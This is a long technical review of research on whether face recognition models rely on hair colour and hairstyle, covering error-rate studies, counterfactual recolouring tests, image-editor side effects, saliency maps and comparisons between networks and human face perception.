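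### Error rates by hair colour

FaceNet dates from 2015 and ArcFace from 2019, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues compared the two on 3.3 million images of about 9,000 people. The table gives false non-match rates at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

| Hair colour | FaceNet, this colour | FaceNet, all others | ArcFace, this colour | ArcFace, all others |
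|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 52.0% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Black | 42.4% | 32.5% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Brown | 39.7% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| Grey | 26.0% | 34.6% | 4.0% | 7.6% |

FaceNet did far worse on blond people than on others, while ArcFace did about equally well on both. According to the study, the two models have the same architecture and training images and differ only in the training loss, so FaceNet's gap can't be fully explained by blond people's photographs being harder to match. At the stricter false match rate of one in 10,000, ArcFace wrongly rejected 12.4% of same-person photo pairs for blond people and 10.2% for others.

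This gap does not show that ArcFace uses blondness. At the same strict rate, ArcFace wrongly rejected 12.3% of women's genuine pairs, almost exactly the figure for blond people. If most of the blond people in the collection are women, whatever makes women harder to recognise could account for the result. Hairstyle could also contribute, since ArcFace wrongly rejected 13.9% of genuine pairs for people with a fringe.

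The study adds to the problem by calculating error rates for each group separately, so the threshold for blond people comes from pairs of different blond people. If they resemble one another more than people in general do, because they share an ancestry or are mostly young women, the threshold has to be higher to keep false matches at one in 10,000. More genuine pairs then fall below it, even if the model ignores hair. A model that uses hair colour could produce the same result, because everyone in the group has the same colour.

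The study also never compares the woman's blonde photograph with her brown-haired one, the case that matters most here, because the first belongs to the blond group and the second to the other. A model could penalise every change from brown to blonde and still show no gap between the groups.

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues checked whether unequal group sizes were responsible for these effects by drawing random groups of the same sizes as the hair-colour groups. The error rates of those random groups differed by less than 6%, so group size explains little. They don't claim to know why hair colour has these effects. Bhatta and colleagues point out that some of the underlying photographs are known to have the wrong name, which is another possible problem.

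### Hairstyle and the accuracy gap between women and men

Face recognition models have long made more false matches and more false non-matches with women than with men. To test whether hairstyle was responsible, Bhatta and colleagues first removed images of bald people and of people with facial hair. They then paired each woman's image with the man's image in which hair covered the most similar set of pixels. They kept a pair only if the area where both people had hair was at least 80% of the area where either did.

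They measured the gap as the difference between women's and men's average similarity scores, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The results for ArcFace are:

| People and collection | Impostor pairs, before | Impostor pairs, after | Genuine pairs, before | Genuine pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, MORPH | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| White, MORPH | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
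| White, second collection | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

A second model, trained on equal numbers of women and men, showed a similar gap before matching and a similar fall after it. A shortage of women in the training data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The size of the fall is less certain, because matching kept only 2,127 images of each sex from about 81,000 images of African-American people. Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of that size, in which the impostor gap averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019. A fall to 0.129 is far too large to be chance. The genuine gap averaged 0.305 with a standard deviation of 0.147, so the matched gap of 0.003 is only about two standard deviations below the average. For white people in MORPH, with 684 images of each sex, both gaps after matching are within two standard deviations of the random average.

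Hair could cause the gap because it covers part of the face or because the model uses hairstyle as evidence of identity, and matching removes both effects. Other results fit the second explanation. Pictures of two different men got higher scores on average when both men were bald than when only one was. Pictures of two different white women got lower scores when hair filled less than a quarter of one crop and more than half of the other than when the amounts of hair were similar. The same was true of two pictures of one woman. But the results for women may also fit the first explanation, because different amounts of hair leave different parts of the face visible. Bhatta and colleagues did not match hair colour, so the study provides little evidence about dye.

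### Accuracy now and after many years

Current systems make far fewer errors than those two models, but recent announcements of NIST's results mostly report rankings, which don't give error rates. In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the search tests, including one against a gallery of mugshots of 12 million people. It also said that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, a relative figure that doesn't give the error rate either. For one-to-one matching, Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that a new algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on mugshots.

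An older report does. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* put Idemia's accuracy on the 12-million mugshot test at 99.88%, which is about one failure in 830 searches. This limits how often a change of hair can have caused a failure. If a share $q$ of the searches involve people whose hair colour has changed, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{hair changed})\le\frac{P(\text{failure})}{q}$$

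Assuming $q$ is 10%, the system failed on at most 1.2% of the people whose hair had changed. The system may still have given hair some weight. In its report on searches, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. If the 99.88% includes such cases as successes, a change of hair could lower many scores without causing a failure, as long as nobody else in the gallery scores higher.

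Accuracy falls as the time between photographs grows. NIST blamed most of the remaining errors on ageing over many years, facial injury and poor images. For one-to-one matching, NIST (2019) adopted mugshots collected over 17 years to measure ageing better. A table of search results in NIST (2021) shows missed matches increasing with the time between two photographs. In February 2023, Idemia led on the 12-million mugshot test, while NEC led on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and CloudWalk on border photographs taken at least ten years apart. These rankings suggest that the best system for recent photographs may not be the best for old ones, but they don't show how much accuracy current systems lose as photographs age.

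Error rates for old photographs would set a tighter limit on the effect of hair, because more people's hair has changed since. In the earlier estimate from Lagos, 34% of people changed between grey and not grey over ten years. If a system wrongly rejected 1% of genuine pairs taken ten years apart, it could have rejected at most about 3% of the people whose hair had changed, whatever the reason for the rejection.

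## How to test whether a model relies on hair

To test whether a model relies on hair colour, researchers recolour the hair in one photograph of a pair and have the model score the pair again. If the edit changed only the hair colour, the change in the score measures the model's reliance on it. Error rates on old photographs can't provide this measure because they combine the effects of changed hair and an older face.

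Comparing existing photographs is easier than running an experiment but can give a different answer. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) reports both kinds of test on programs that classify faces. Skin colour seemed to have a significant effect on errors in ordinary photographs, but it had no significant effect in synthetic faces that differed in one property at a time, where age, hair length and facial hair did. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applies the experimental method to three face recognition models, using 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces.

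### Recolouring one photograph in a pair

A test of hair colour could go as follows:

1. Collect genuine and impostor pairs, and sort them by whether the hair colours match.
2. Score every pair with the model.
3. Recolour the hair in one image, so that matching colours differ or differing colours match.
4. Score the pair again. Record the change in the score and whether the decision changed.
5. Repeat with the other image and with several colours.

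Each edit should change only one attribute. If it changes several, estimating the effect of hair colour requires a statistical model. *AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), for example, collected human judgements of similarity on faces with between 3 and 15 attributes edited at once, sometimes including hair colour.

The test needs pairs of images showing the same woman with different hair colours and pairs showing different women with the same hair colour. A model could match the first kind correctly and still mistake the two women in the second kind for one person.

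Counting changed decisions has a precedent in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), which calls the measure the "rate of flipped predictions". The researchers marked areas by hand on 160 celebrity photographs, and an image generator lengthened or shortened the hair within those areas. Their classifiers label a single image. In face matching, whether a decision flips also depends on how close the pair's score was to the threshold, as these invented results for a threshold of 0.35 show:

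| Pair and edit | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same woman, hair made different | 0.50 | 0.44 | accepts both times |
| Same woman, one poor photograph, hair made different | 0.38 | 0.32 | now rejects wrongly |
| Two women, fairly alike, hair made the same | 0.31 | 0.36 | now accepts wrongly |
| Two women, little alike, hair made the same | 0.05 | 0.10 | rejects both times |

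Half of these decisions flip. If every pair were like the first or last, none would flip, even though the scores would change just as much. The change in score is therefore more informative about the model than the share of flips, which describes the consequences for a particular set of pairs.

### Putting the change on a common scale

Changes in score are hard to compare between models, because a drop of 0.06 may be large for one network and small for another. Converting scores into log likelihood ratios solves this. Researchers take a separate set of pairs whose identities they know and fit a curve, usually by logistic regression:

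$$\lambda(S)=\ln\frac{p(S\mid\text{same})}{p(S\mid\text{different})}\approx a+bS$$

If the set contains equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, the regression gives $a$ and $b$ directly. Otherwise they subtract the logarithm of the ratio of genuine to impostor pairs from $a$. The measured weight of the edit is the shift it causes on this scale:

$$w=\lambda(S_{\text{after}})-\lambda(S_{\text{before}})=b\,(S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}})$$

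Suppose that $a=-6$ and $b=20$ (again, invented numbers). The woman's two brown-haired photographs score 0.50, so $\lambda$ is 4 and the likelihood ratio is about 55. After the edit they score 0.44, so $\lambda$ is 2.8 and the ratio is about 16. The measured weight is −1.2, which means the new colour cut the likelihood ratio to 30% of its earlier value. If a second model has $b=8$ and its score falls by 0.10, its measured weight is −0.8, so it gives hair less weight than the first model even though its score fell further.

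The edit turns a match into a mismatch, so this number should be compared with the logarithm of the mismatch ratio divided by the match ratio. In the invented four-colour population, that logarithm is −2.9 if people keep their hair colour 90% of the time and −1.1 if they keep it 60% of the time.

The curve has to stay the same before and after the edit, because refitting it to edited images would absorb part of the effect. It should also be fitted to pairs like those the system will compare, since blurred or old photographs usually give a smaller $b$. An average weight can hide variation between pairs, since a mean of −0.3 might come from a small shift in every pair or from a shift of −3 in one pair out of ten.

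### Keeping the rest of the face fixed

The biggest practical difficulty is that image editors often make unrequested changes. Many editors change an attribute by moving the image's internal representation in a direction that corresponds to it. According to *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), these directions often overlap, so changing one attribute alters others too.

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editors that follow written instructions. They counted about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. The most common patterns involved hair edits, and several editors turned the hair brown when the instruction asked only for a bob cut. One very poor editor raises the average, but the other five still made 15 to 32 unrequested changes per 100 hair instructions, depending on the editor and the photographs.

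These counts probably miss the changes that matter most here, such as a slightly narrower nose, because they cover only hair, beards, moustaches, hats, glasses and head position. An AI model did the counting, and its descriptions of faces agreed with people's only about 80% of the time.

Nair and colleagues also found more unrequested changes in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men, and of older people. A hair test that used these editors could therefore make a recogniser seem to rely more on hair for those groups only because the editor had changed their faces more.

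A recogniser's score cannot show how much damage an edit did. Nair and colleagues used a standard recogniser to compare edited images with real photographs of the same celebrity. On one of their two photograph collections, four successive edits to hair or facial hair reduced similarity by an average of 17% with the best editor and 84% with the worst. The recogniser was the same throughout, so most of that difference must come from the editors. The 17% fall with the best editor could come from damage that editor did or from the recogniser's reliance on hair.

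Nair and colleagues treat the whole fall as a failure to preserve identity. *Stable-Hair v2* (2025), which describes a tool for transferring hairstyles, also grades edits by a recogniser's similarity score. This is a reasonable way to compare editing tools, but it is circular in a test of the recogniser, because a recogniser that relies on hair will give even a perfect hair edit a low score. Researchers who choose the editor with the highest scores, or discard images that the recogniser rejects, therefore remove evidence that the recogniser relies on hair.

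The control therefore has to be independent of any recogniser. Researchers can compare the pixels outside the hair before and after the edit, as *Stable-Hair v2* also does. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reports a similar check for edits meant to change only the face. Across 480 image pairs, the average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face area and 0.022 outside it, so the rest of the image still changed slightly. In a hair test, researchers can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the hair, so that errors can remain only along the hairline.

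Testers can also ask people whether the face has changed. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) describes a collection of synthetic face images whose makers gathered nine human judgements per attribute for each image, partly to confirm that the apparent identity had stayed the same. For a hair test, the judges should see the faces with the hair covered, because people treat a change of hair as a change of identity and might reject edits that left the face unchanged.

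Recolouring existing hair with ordinary image software is safer than generating a new hairstyle, because hairstyle-transfer tools often distort the geometry of the face (Bui-Huynh, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval*).

### Unfamiliar images and changed pixels

Even an edit that leaves the face intact can lower a score by making the image unlike anything in the training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) counts how often a face detector fails on edited images, which catches severe damage but not subtle traces of editing. A better control is a sham edit, in which the software processes the hair the same way but restores its original colour. Another is to recolour the hair in both images of a pair, so that both carry traces of editing but the hair still matches.

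Hair can also fill nearly half of a woman's face crop, so changing its colour might affect the model's output because so many pixels change. To check this, researchers can change the colour of an equally large part of the background by the same amount. Skin would be a poor control because it carries information about identity.

Invented results for the model with $b = 20$ show how the controls would be used:

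| Edit to two brown-haired photographs of one woman | Measured weight |
|---|---|
| Hair in one image made blonde | −1.2 |
| Hair in one image processed but left brown | −0.3 |
| Hair in both images made the same blonde | −0.4 |
| Equal area of background recoloured in one image | −0.2 |

About −0.3 of the effect seems to come from the processing, which leaves roughly −0.9 for the difference in hair colour. This subtraction assumes that the two effects add together, which may be only approximately true. If the second row had been −1.1, the test would have shown almost nothing about hair colour.

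Real photographs avoid traces of editing. Hadrian, the beard test by Wu and colleagues, uses them to test both directions. But real pairs also differ in ways other than hair, and choosing which pairs to include can bias the test. Wu and colleagues left out genuine pairs that a recogniser scored below 0.3, in case the photographs were mislabelled. This may have removed some correctly labelled pairs in which the beard had lowered the score most.

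### Removing hair instead of recolouring it

Covering the hair is easier than recolouring it, but covering only removes the hair's evidence, whereas recolouring makes the hair contradict the rest of the face. In the invented population, where a person's hair colour has a 90% chance of staying the same, matching hair adds about 1.0 to an ideal recogniser's log likelihood ratio. Covering the hair would therefore lower the ratio by 1.0, and recolouring it would lower the ratio by 2.9. If people kept their colour 99.9% of the time, the drops would be 1.1 and 7.6. A recogniser that treated different hair as near-proof of a different person could therefore seem to hardly rely on hair if it were tested only by covering it.

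This affects the best-known claim that a particular model does not rely on hair. *Identity-Driven DeepFake Detection* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2020) introduced OuterFace, a system for detecting fake videos. Most face swaps put one person's eyes, nose and mouth on another person's head. OuterFace hides much of the inner face and compares the rest with a reference photograph of the person supposedly shown. It could easily use hair to detect a swap, since the hair in a swapped video belongs to someone else.

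To test whether OuterFace relies on hair, Dong and colleagues located the hair with a second program and blanked it out. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that OuterFace ranks a random real image above a random fake one. The last two columns give the share of these comparisons that OuterFace gets wrong, calculated from the reported AUC.

| Collection | AUC with hair | AUC without hair | Wrong with hair | Wrong without hair |
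|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 98.24% | 97.20% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Google DeepFake Detection | 97.93% | 95.53% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Celeb-DF | 96.61% | 94.09% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Vox-DeepFake | 90.61% | 88.15% | 9.4% | 11.9% |

Dong and colleagues call the decrease slight and conclude that OuterFace "does not rely on such changeful attributes". The decrease is small in percentage points, but blanking the hair increased wrong comparisons by about a quarter on Vox-DeepFake and more than doubled them on Google's collection. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if blanking the hair lowered every score equally.

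The increase in errors doesn't prove that the model relies on hair either. Dong and colleagues point out that OuterFace never saw images with blanked hair during training, which alone could have made it less accurate. They expect that a version trained on such images would do about as well as the original. That may be true, but it would show only that a model can manage without hair, and the original might still rely on it. The blanked area also keeps the outline of the hair, so some information about the hairstyle remains.

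The results therefore don't show whether OuterFace relies on hair a good deal or not at all. They also don't show what it would do if a politician dyed her hair between the reference photograph and a genuine video. Recolouring the hair in the genuine images would test that, and a fall in their scores would mean that the system is more likely to call real videos fake.

### Saliency maps and conflicting cues

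Saliency maps mark the regions of an image that influence a model's output. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, make them by covering random parts of a face. Their method generates 500 masks, each with ten square patches that darken the image by random amounts. It applies each mask to one photograph and scores the result against the other photograph, which stays uncovered. The value of the map at pixel $(i,j)$ is a correlation across the masks:

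$$M(i,j)=\mathrm{corr}_k\big(m_k(i,j),\,S_k\big)$$

Here $m_k(i,j)$ is the share of the pixel's brightness that mask $k$ lets through, and $S_k$ is the resulting score. A positive value means the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, so the region supports a match, while a negative value means the region counts against a match. If the hair is brown in one image and blonde in the other, negative values over the hair would suggest that the model treats the difference as evidence of two people.

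Lu and colleagues checked their maps by covering the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how fast accuracy fell. They also ran the method on a network with random parameters, and the maps became meaningless, as expected. These checks show that the maps depend on the model and identify regions that affect accuracy, but not which property of a region matters. Each patch is more than a quarter as wide as the face crop, so it often covers hair and forehead together. Darkening blonde hair removes detail but can also make the hair look brown, so the effects of the two changes are mixed.

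Williford and colleagues used an "inpainting game" to check whether a map was correct. They changed a known part of a face to create a slightly different person, then checked whether the map highlighted that part. Lu and colleagues describe the underlying approach as comparing three images, the first two of the same person and the third of someone else, to find the regions that make the first resemble the second and differ from the third. They object that a face recogniser judges each pair separately. For hair, the edited image is more useful than the map, because rescoring it directly measures how the edit changes the score.

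Maps also depend on choices unrelated to the model. LIME, a widely used method, alters an input slightly and fits a simple model to the results. Galdi and colleagues warn that its explanations are sometimes unstable and depend on how the input is altered. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, found that noses made up between 18.9% and 29.7% of the regions most important to the nine models they tested. The researchers choose the cut-off that determines which pixels count as important. Their method also keeps only positive contributions to a match, so it would miss a model's use of different hair as evidence against a match.

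Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026) made cues conflict instead. In *Shape vs. Texture*, a study from Brno University of Technology, they built synthetic faces whose three-dimensional shape and surface texture they could swap independently, so a face could match a person in texture but not in shape, or the reverse. The four recognition models they tested tended to favour texture, and decisions based on texture relied more on the area around the eyes.

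Hair colour is closer to texture than to shape, so this result makes reliance on it somewhat more plausible. But skin also has texture, and the study does not measure hair separately. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that such tests show which cue a model follows when two conflict, but not how much it depends on either in ordinary recognition. Recolouring hair also creates a conflict, so the weight measured for hair applies to pairs in which the hair conflicts with the face.

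Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, come closer to a test of hair colour. They used an image generator to vary one attribute at a time in 40 synthetic people and followed how each embedding moved. For nearby embeddings $e$ and $e'$ of the same person, let $v(e)$ and $v(e')$ be the directions in which they move when the hair colour changes slightly, both scaled to length 1. Their "invariance energy" is the average of

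$$1-v(e)\cdot v(e')$$

The measure is 0 if all the embeddings move in the same direction and 1 if the directions are on average at right angles. Leroy and colleagues interpret a low value as sensitivity to the attribute. FaceNet had the lowest values for every attribute, and AdaFace was slightly more sensitive to hair colour than ArcFace.

Scaling the directions to length 1 makes different attributes comparable, but it discards the size of the movement. A model could have an energy near 0 because hair colour always moves its embeddings the same way, even if the movement is too small to affect any decision. Leroy and colleagues also used the closeness of the recognisers' embeddings to confirm that their generator had preserved identity, which is the same circularity as before.

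*SCOUT* (2026) changes attributes directly in the embedding instead of editing the image, so it leaves no editing traces in the photograph. This method shows how the score responds to a change in the embedding, but not how far real hair dye would move the embedding.

### Asking a model for its reasons

General-purpose models that accept images can compare two faces and give written reasons for their answer, such as that the noses match and the hair could be dyed. Reading these reasons would be a much easier test than editing thousands of photographs, if the stated reasons were the ones that determined the answer.

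Some of these explanations are about a different model's decision. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 to explain the similarity judgements of AdaFace, a specialised recogniser. GPT-4o gave the best explanations, and Gemini gave no meaningful ones. Newer models may write better explanations, but they would still have no information about what AdaFace had used. They could give a sensible account of why two faces look alike that has nothing to do with AdaFace's score.

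*VerLM* (2026) describes a model that decides whether two faces match and explains its decision. The explanations it was trained on imitate human ones, so it learns what a person would say about the faces. People readily mention hair, so the model may learn to mention it whether or not hair affects its decisions.

Grading a model's explanations doesn't necessarily reveal whether it relied on hair. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes scoring whether an explanation fits the image and whether it rules out other answers, but gives examples of wrong answers whose explanations scored highly. A statement that one woman is blonde and the other brown-haired can be accurate and relevant without having influenced the decision. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, cites earlier findings that models also invent evidence when asked to justify an answer.

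The recolouring test can show whether a model's stated reasons match its reliance on hair. Suppose a model explains its decisions on 200 pairs and cites hair in 120 of them. Recolouring the hair changes its decision in 12 of those 120 pairs and in 8 of the other 80. The rate is 10% in both groups, so the stated reasons don't help predict when hair affects the model's decision. If the rates were 30% and 2%, the stated reasons would be a useful guide. These models can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers need to ask about each unedited pair several times to measure how often the decision changes without recolouring.

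Another approach is to measure how much each facial area contributed to a decision, then have a language model explain the decision from those measurements. *Found in Translation* (2025) gives language models these measurements in a table. One table gives −0.0039 for the right eye and +0.0010 for the right side of the nose. The explanation is then based on measurements, but it can cover only the areas somebody measured. That table covers areas of the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and forehead but not hair, so an explanation faithful to it would leave out hair even if hair had determined the decision.

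## How people's and models' weighting of cues compares

A person and a model may both treat different hair as evidence of a different person but give it different weights. Researchers compare people with models by testing whether the same changes to faces affect both similarly, whether both make mistakes on the same pairs of faces, or whether both judge the same faces to be similar. All three methods can show close agreement even when the person and the model use different cues.

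### Comparing effects, errors and similarities

The most direct way to compare how people and a model weight cues is to show both the same altered faces. People give ratings and a model gives similarity scores, so the effects need a common scale. The calibration that converts a model's scores into log likelihood ratios would also work for people's ratings. If recolouring the hair lowered the log likelihood ratio by 1.8 for people and by 0.9 for the model, people would be giving hair colour twice as much weight as the model does. The method covers only the cues that researchers choose to alter, and if they alter several at once, it measures only the total effect.

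Comparing errors requires no altered faces. A person and a model who are both usually right will agree on most pairs by chance, and a measure called error consistency corrects for this. If the person is right on a share $p$ of the pairs and the model on a share $q$, then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 pairs right, so that $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68:

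| Errors in common | Pairs where both are right or both wrong | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |

A model and a person may weight hair colour differently even when a $\kappa$ of 0.5 suggests substantial agreement. The 12 errors they share may all come from blurred photographs, while the model's other eight errors all involve dyed hair and none of the person's other eight do. Calculating $\kappa$ separately for pairs in which the hair has changed would reveal this difference.

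Error consistency is also hard to interpret when people and the model differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose people make 148 errors on 6,000 pairs and a model makes 12, which is realistic for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Even if people also made all 12 of the model's errors, $\kappa$ would be only 0.15.

Ratings of certainty provide more information than right and wrong answers. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people and a network compared photographs of identical twins. People's ratings of how sure they were correlated with the network's scores in six of nine conditions. This shows that people and the network often found the same pairs alike, but it doesn't show which cues made those pairs look alike.

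Comparing similarity structure extends this idea to every pair in a set of faces. Fifteen faces make 105 pairs. Researchers collect people's dissimilarity ratings $d^{\,\text{people}}_{ij}$ for faces $i$ and $j$, measure the distances $d^{\,\text{model}}_{ij}$ between the model's embeddings, and correlate the two lists:

$$r=\mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(d^{\,\text{people}}_{ij},\,d^{\,\text{model}}_{ij}\big)$$

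A high correlation can hide a difference in criteria when cues occur together. If all the blond men in the set have blue eyes and all the others have brown hair and brown eyes, a person who relies on hair and a model that relies on eye colour will sort the pairs the same way.

Abudarham and Yovel (2019), in *A human-like view-invariant representation of faces in deep neural networks*, compared people and networks less directly. They used four photographs of each of 15 white men, two from the front and two with the head turned by different amounts. Forty people rated the similarity of all 105 pairs of men, each person seeing only one view. Abudarham and Yovel then correlated the ratings for one set of frontal photographs with the ratings for each of the other sets, and did the same with the distances between faces in two networks. People and a network trained on faces each kept much the same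 ordering of pairs when the heads were turned slightly, but a network trained to recognise objects did not.

These correlations measure how consistent each system is with itself across views, so people and the network could both be consistent while disagreeing about which men look alike. In a later version of the experiment, Abudarham and Yovel (2020) found higher correlations in the face-trained network than in people. They point out that different people rated each view, which may have lowered the human correlations.

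### Networks trained on faces and networks trained on objects

The Tel Aviv group's main comparison uses the altered faces from its experiments on people. For each of 25 faces, the group paired a reference photograph with four others: a second photograph of the same person, that second photograph with critical features replaced, the second photograph with non-critical features replaced, and a photograph of somebody else. For people, the dissimilarity of a pair comes from their ratings, and for a network it is the distance between the two embeddings.

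In the 2019 test, Abudarham and Yovel used OpenFace, a face recogniser released in 2016, and a ready-made network trained on objects. Replacing critical features changed OpenFace's representation of a face about as much as switching to a different person's face, and significantly more than replacing non-critical features. In the object network, the effects of replacing critical and non-critical features did not differ significantly.

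The two networks had different training histories, so Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021), in *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, made a better-controlled comparison. They trained a face network with the same design (Inception-V3) as the object network, using 300 photographs of each of 1,000 people. The object network had learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, accuracy was 96.5% for the face network, 69.8% for the object network and 97.5% for people.

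The face network again reacted more to critical than to non-critical replacements. The object network did too, but the gap was significantly smaller. In the 2020 version of the study, the gap was 1.56 standard deviations in the face network and 0.67 in the object network. Training on faces therefore seems to strengthen a sensitivity that training on objects already produces to some extent.

The face network's pattern of distances across the four kinds of pair was much closer to people's than the object network's was, but it still differed significantly from people's.

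Abudarham and colleagues compared the raw pixels and found no significant difference between critical and non-critical replacements, which is evidence against the explanation that the critical ones changed the pictures more. They also examined all 17 layers of each network, which process the image in sequence and each produce a description of the face. The early layers of both networks reacted about equally to critical and non-critical features. The two networks differed only in the last three to five layers.

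They then retrained only the final layers of the object network on faces. Retraining the last layer raised its accuracy to 83.3%, but its distances still differed clearly from those of the face network. Retraining one more layer raised accuracy to 95.7% and produced nearly the same distances as full training on faces. Most of what a network learns from objects is therefore usable for faces, and a little further training changes which features it emphasises.

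Sensitivity to critical features correlated 0.98 with face-matching accuracy across the layers of the face network. Abudarham and colleagues take this as evidence that the features are important for recognition. But the layers are successive steps of one computation, so anything that increases steadily from the first to the last will correlate strongly with accuracy. Showing that the features cause the accuracy would require a network that had learned to ignore them.

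A second design, VGG-16, gave similar results. Abudarham and colleagues also found that both face networks represented two different men facing the camera as less alike than two views of the same man, while the object networks did the opposite. The photographs included the hair and ears, and hair colour stays the same when the head turns, so a network could pass this test partly by relying on hair.

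### What a network has to see

To find out what kind of experience produces this sensitivity, Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, trained VGG-16 on 64 sets of photographs of white people. The sets had 2 to 1,000 people, with 1 to 300 photographs of each. For sets with up to 100 people, they repeated the training with 30 different selections and averaged the results.

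Networks needed to be trained on many people and several photographs of each. Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild never exceeded 75% with fewer than ten people, however many photographs there were of each, or with fewer than five photographs per person, even with 1,000 people. The need for several photographs is to be expected, since a single photograph of each person contains no information about within-person variation.

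Rosemblaum and colleagues tested each network on the same 25 altered faces. In networks with little training, critical and non-critical replacements had about the same effect, much as they do in a comparison of raw pixels. With training on more people and more photographs, the distances became more like those of a network trained on over 8,000 people, in which critical replacements had as large an effect as a change of person.

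The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy and in tolerance to turned heads among the 64 networks is predictable from their sensitivity to each kind of feature.

| Sensitivity to | Accuracy at matching faces | Tolerance to turned heads |
|---|---|---|
| Critical features | 89% | 86% |
| Non-critical features | 30% | 21% |

Non-critical features also had a linear relationship with performance, though a much weaker one than critical features had. Rosemblaum and colleagues write that there was no such relationship, but their 2024 preprint gives a correlation with accuracy of 0.56, which is too large to dismiss in a sample of 64 networks. More experience apparently made the networks react more to both kinds of change, and much more consistently to the critical kind.

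The study varied the number of photographs but not what changed between them. A useful experiment on hair would keep the number of photographs fixed and vary how often people's hair changes between them. Rosemblaum and colleagues propose studying specific properties of the training images next, naming pose, expression and lighting.

The networks also learned from very different experience than people. Rosemblaum and colleagues cite head-camera studies which found that babies in their first year mostly see three people, in many views. A network trained on only three people would recognise faces poorly. Similar sensitivity in adults and networks therefore doesn't show that they acquired it in the same way.

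The 2025 study confirms the 2021 result with many more networks, but it comes from the same laboratory, uses the same altered faces and relies on a network design from 2014. The networks in the 2021 study are also weak by current standards. Their accuracies of 96.5% and 94.3% mean 210 and 342 errors on the 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, on which the best models in the beard study made about 11. Within these experiments, more accurate networks were more sensitive to critical features, so current recognisers may well be sensitive too. Confirming this would require testing them, preferably with new faces.

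### Hair as one feature out of five

The main results of all these network experiments come from changing the five critical features together, so, like the experiments on people, they say little about hair alone. Invented numbers show the problem, assuming that the effects of the features add up:

| Feature replaced | Effect on people | Effect on network A | Effect on network B |
|---|---|---|---|
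| Lip thickness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hair | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Eye colour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Eye shape | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Eyebrow thickness | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Network A relies on hair twice as much as people do and network B does not use it, yet both look perfectly human-like when all five features change. The 2021 paper refers to a supplementary figure on the contribution of individual features, but its text contains no conclusion about hair based on that figure.

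Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2025 paper states how much hair the networks received, either. The original photographs of the altered faces included the hair and ears, but in both studies software detected and aligned each face before the network processed it. If the software cropped out most of the hair, the other four features could still have produced the result.

Abudarham and colleagues claim only that the information the networks and the brain both use is correlated with features such as lip thickness. They do not suggest that either has a part that responds to lip thickness. For hair, even the claim of correlation may not extend to groups whose hair colour varies little.

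In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained versions of the LightCNN-9 network from scratch on photographs of either white or Black people. The table gives the share of genuine pairs each version accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

| Training faces | White faces accepted | Black faces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Black | 28.9% | 84.3% |

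Nagpal and colleagues also mapped the regions to which each network responded most. The network trained on white faces responded more to the face as a whole, especially its boundary, while the one trained on Black faces responded to the lips and the area above the eyes. In the studies of people they cite for comparison, white participants used hair colour and texture, eye colour and face shape to describe and identify other white people, while Black participants focused more on the nose and mouth when identifying other Black people.

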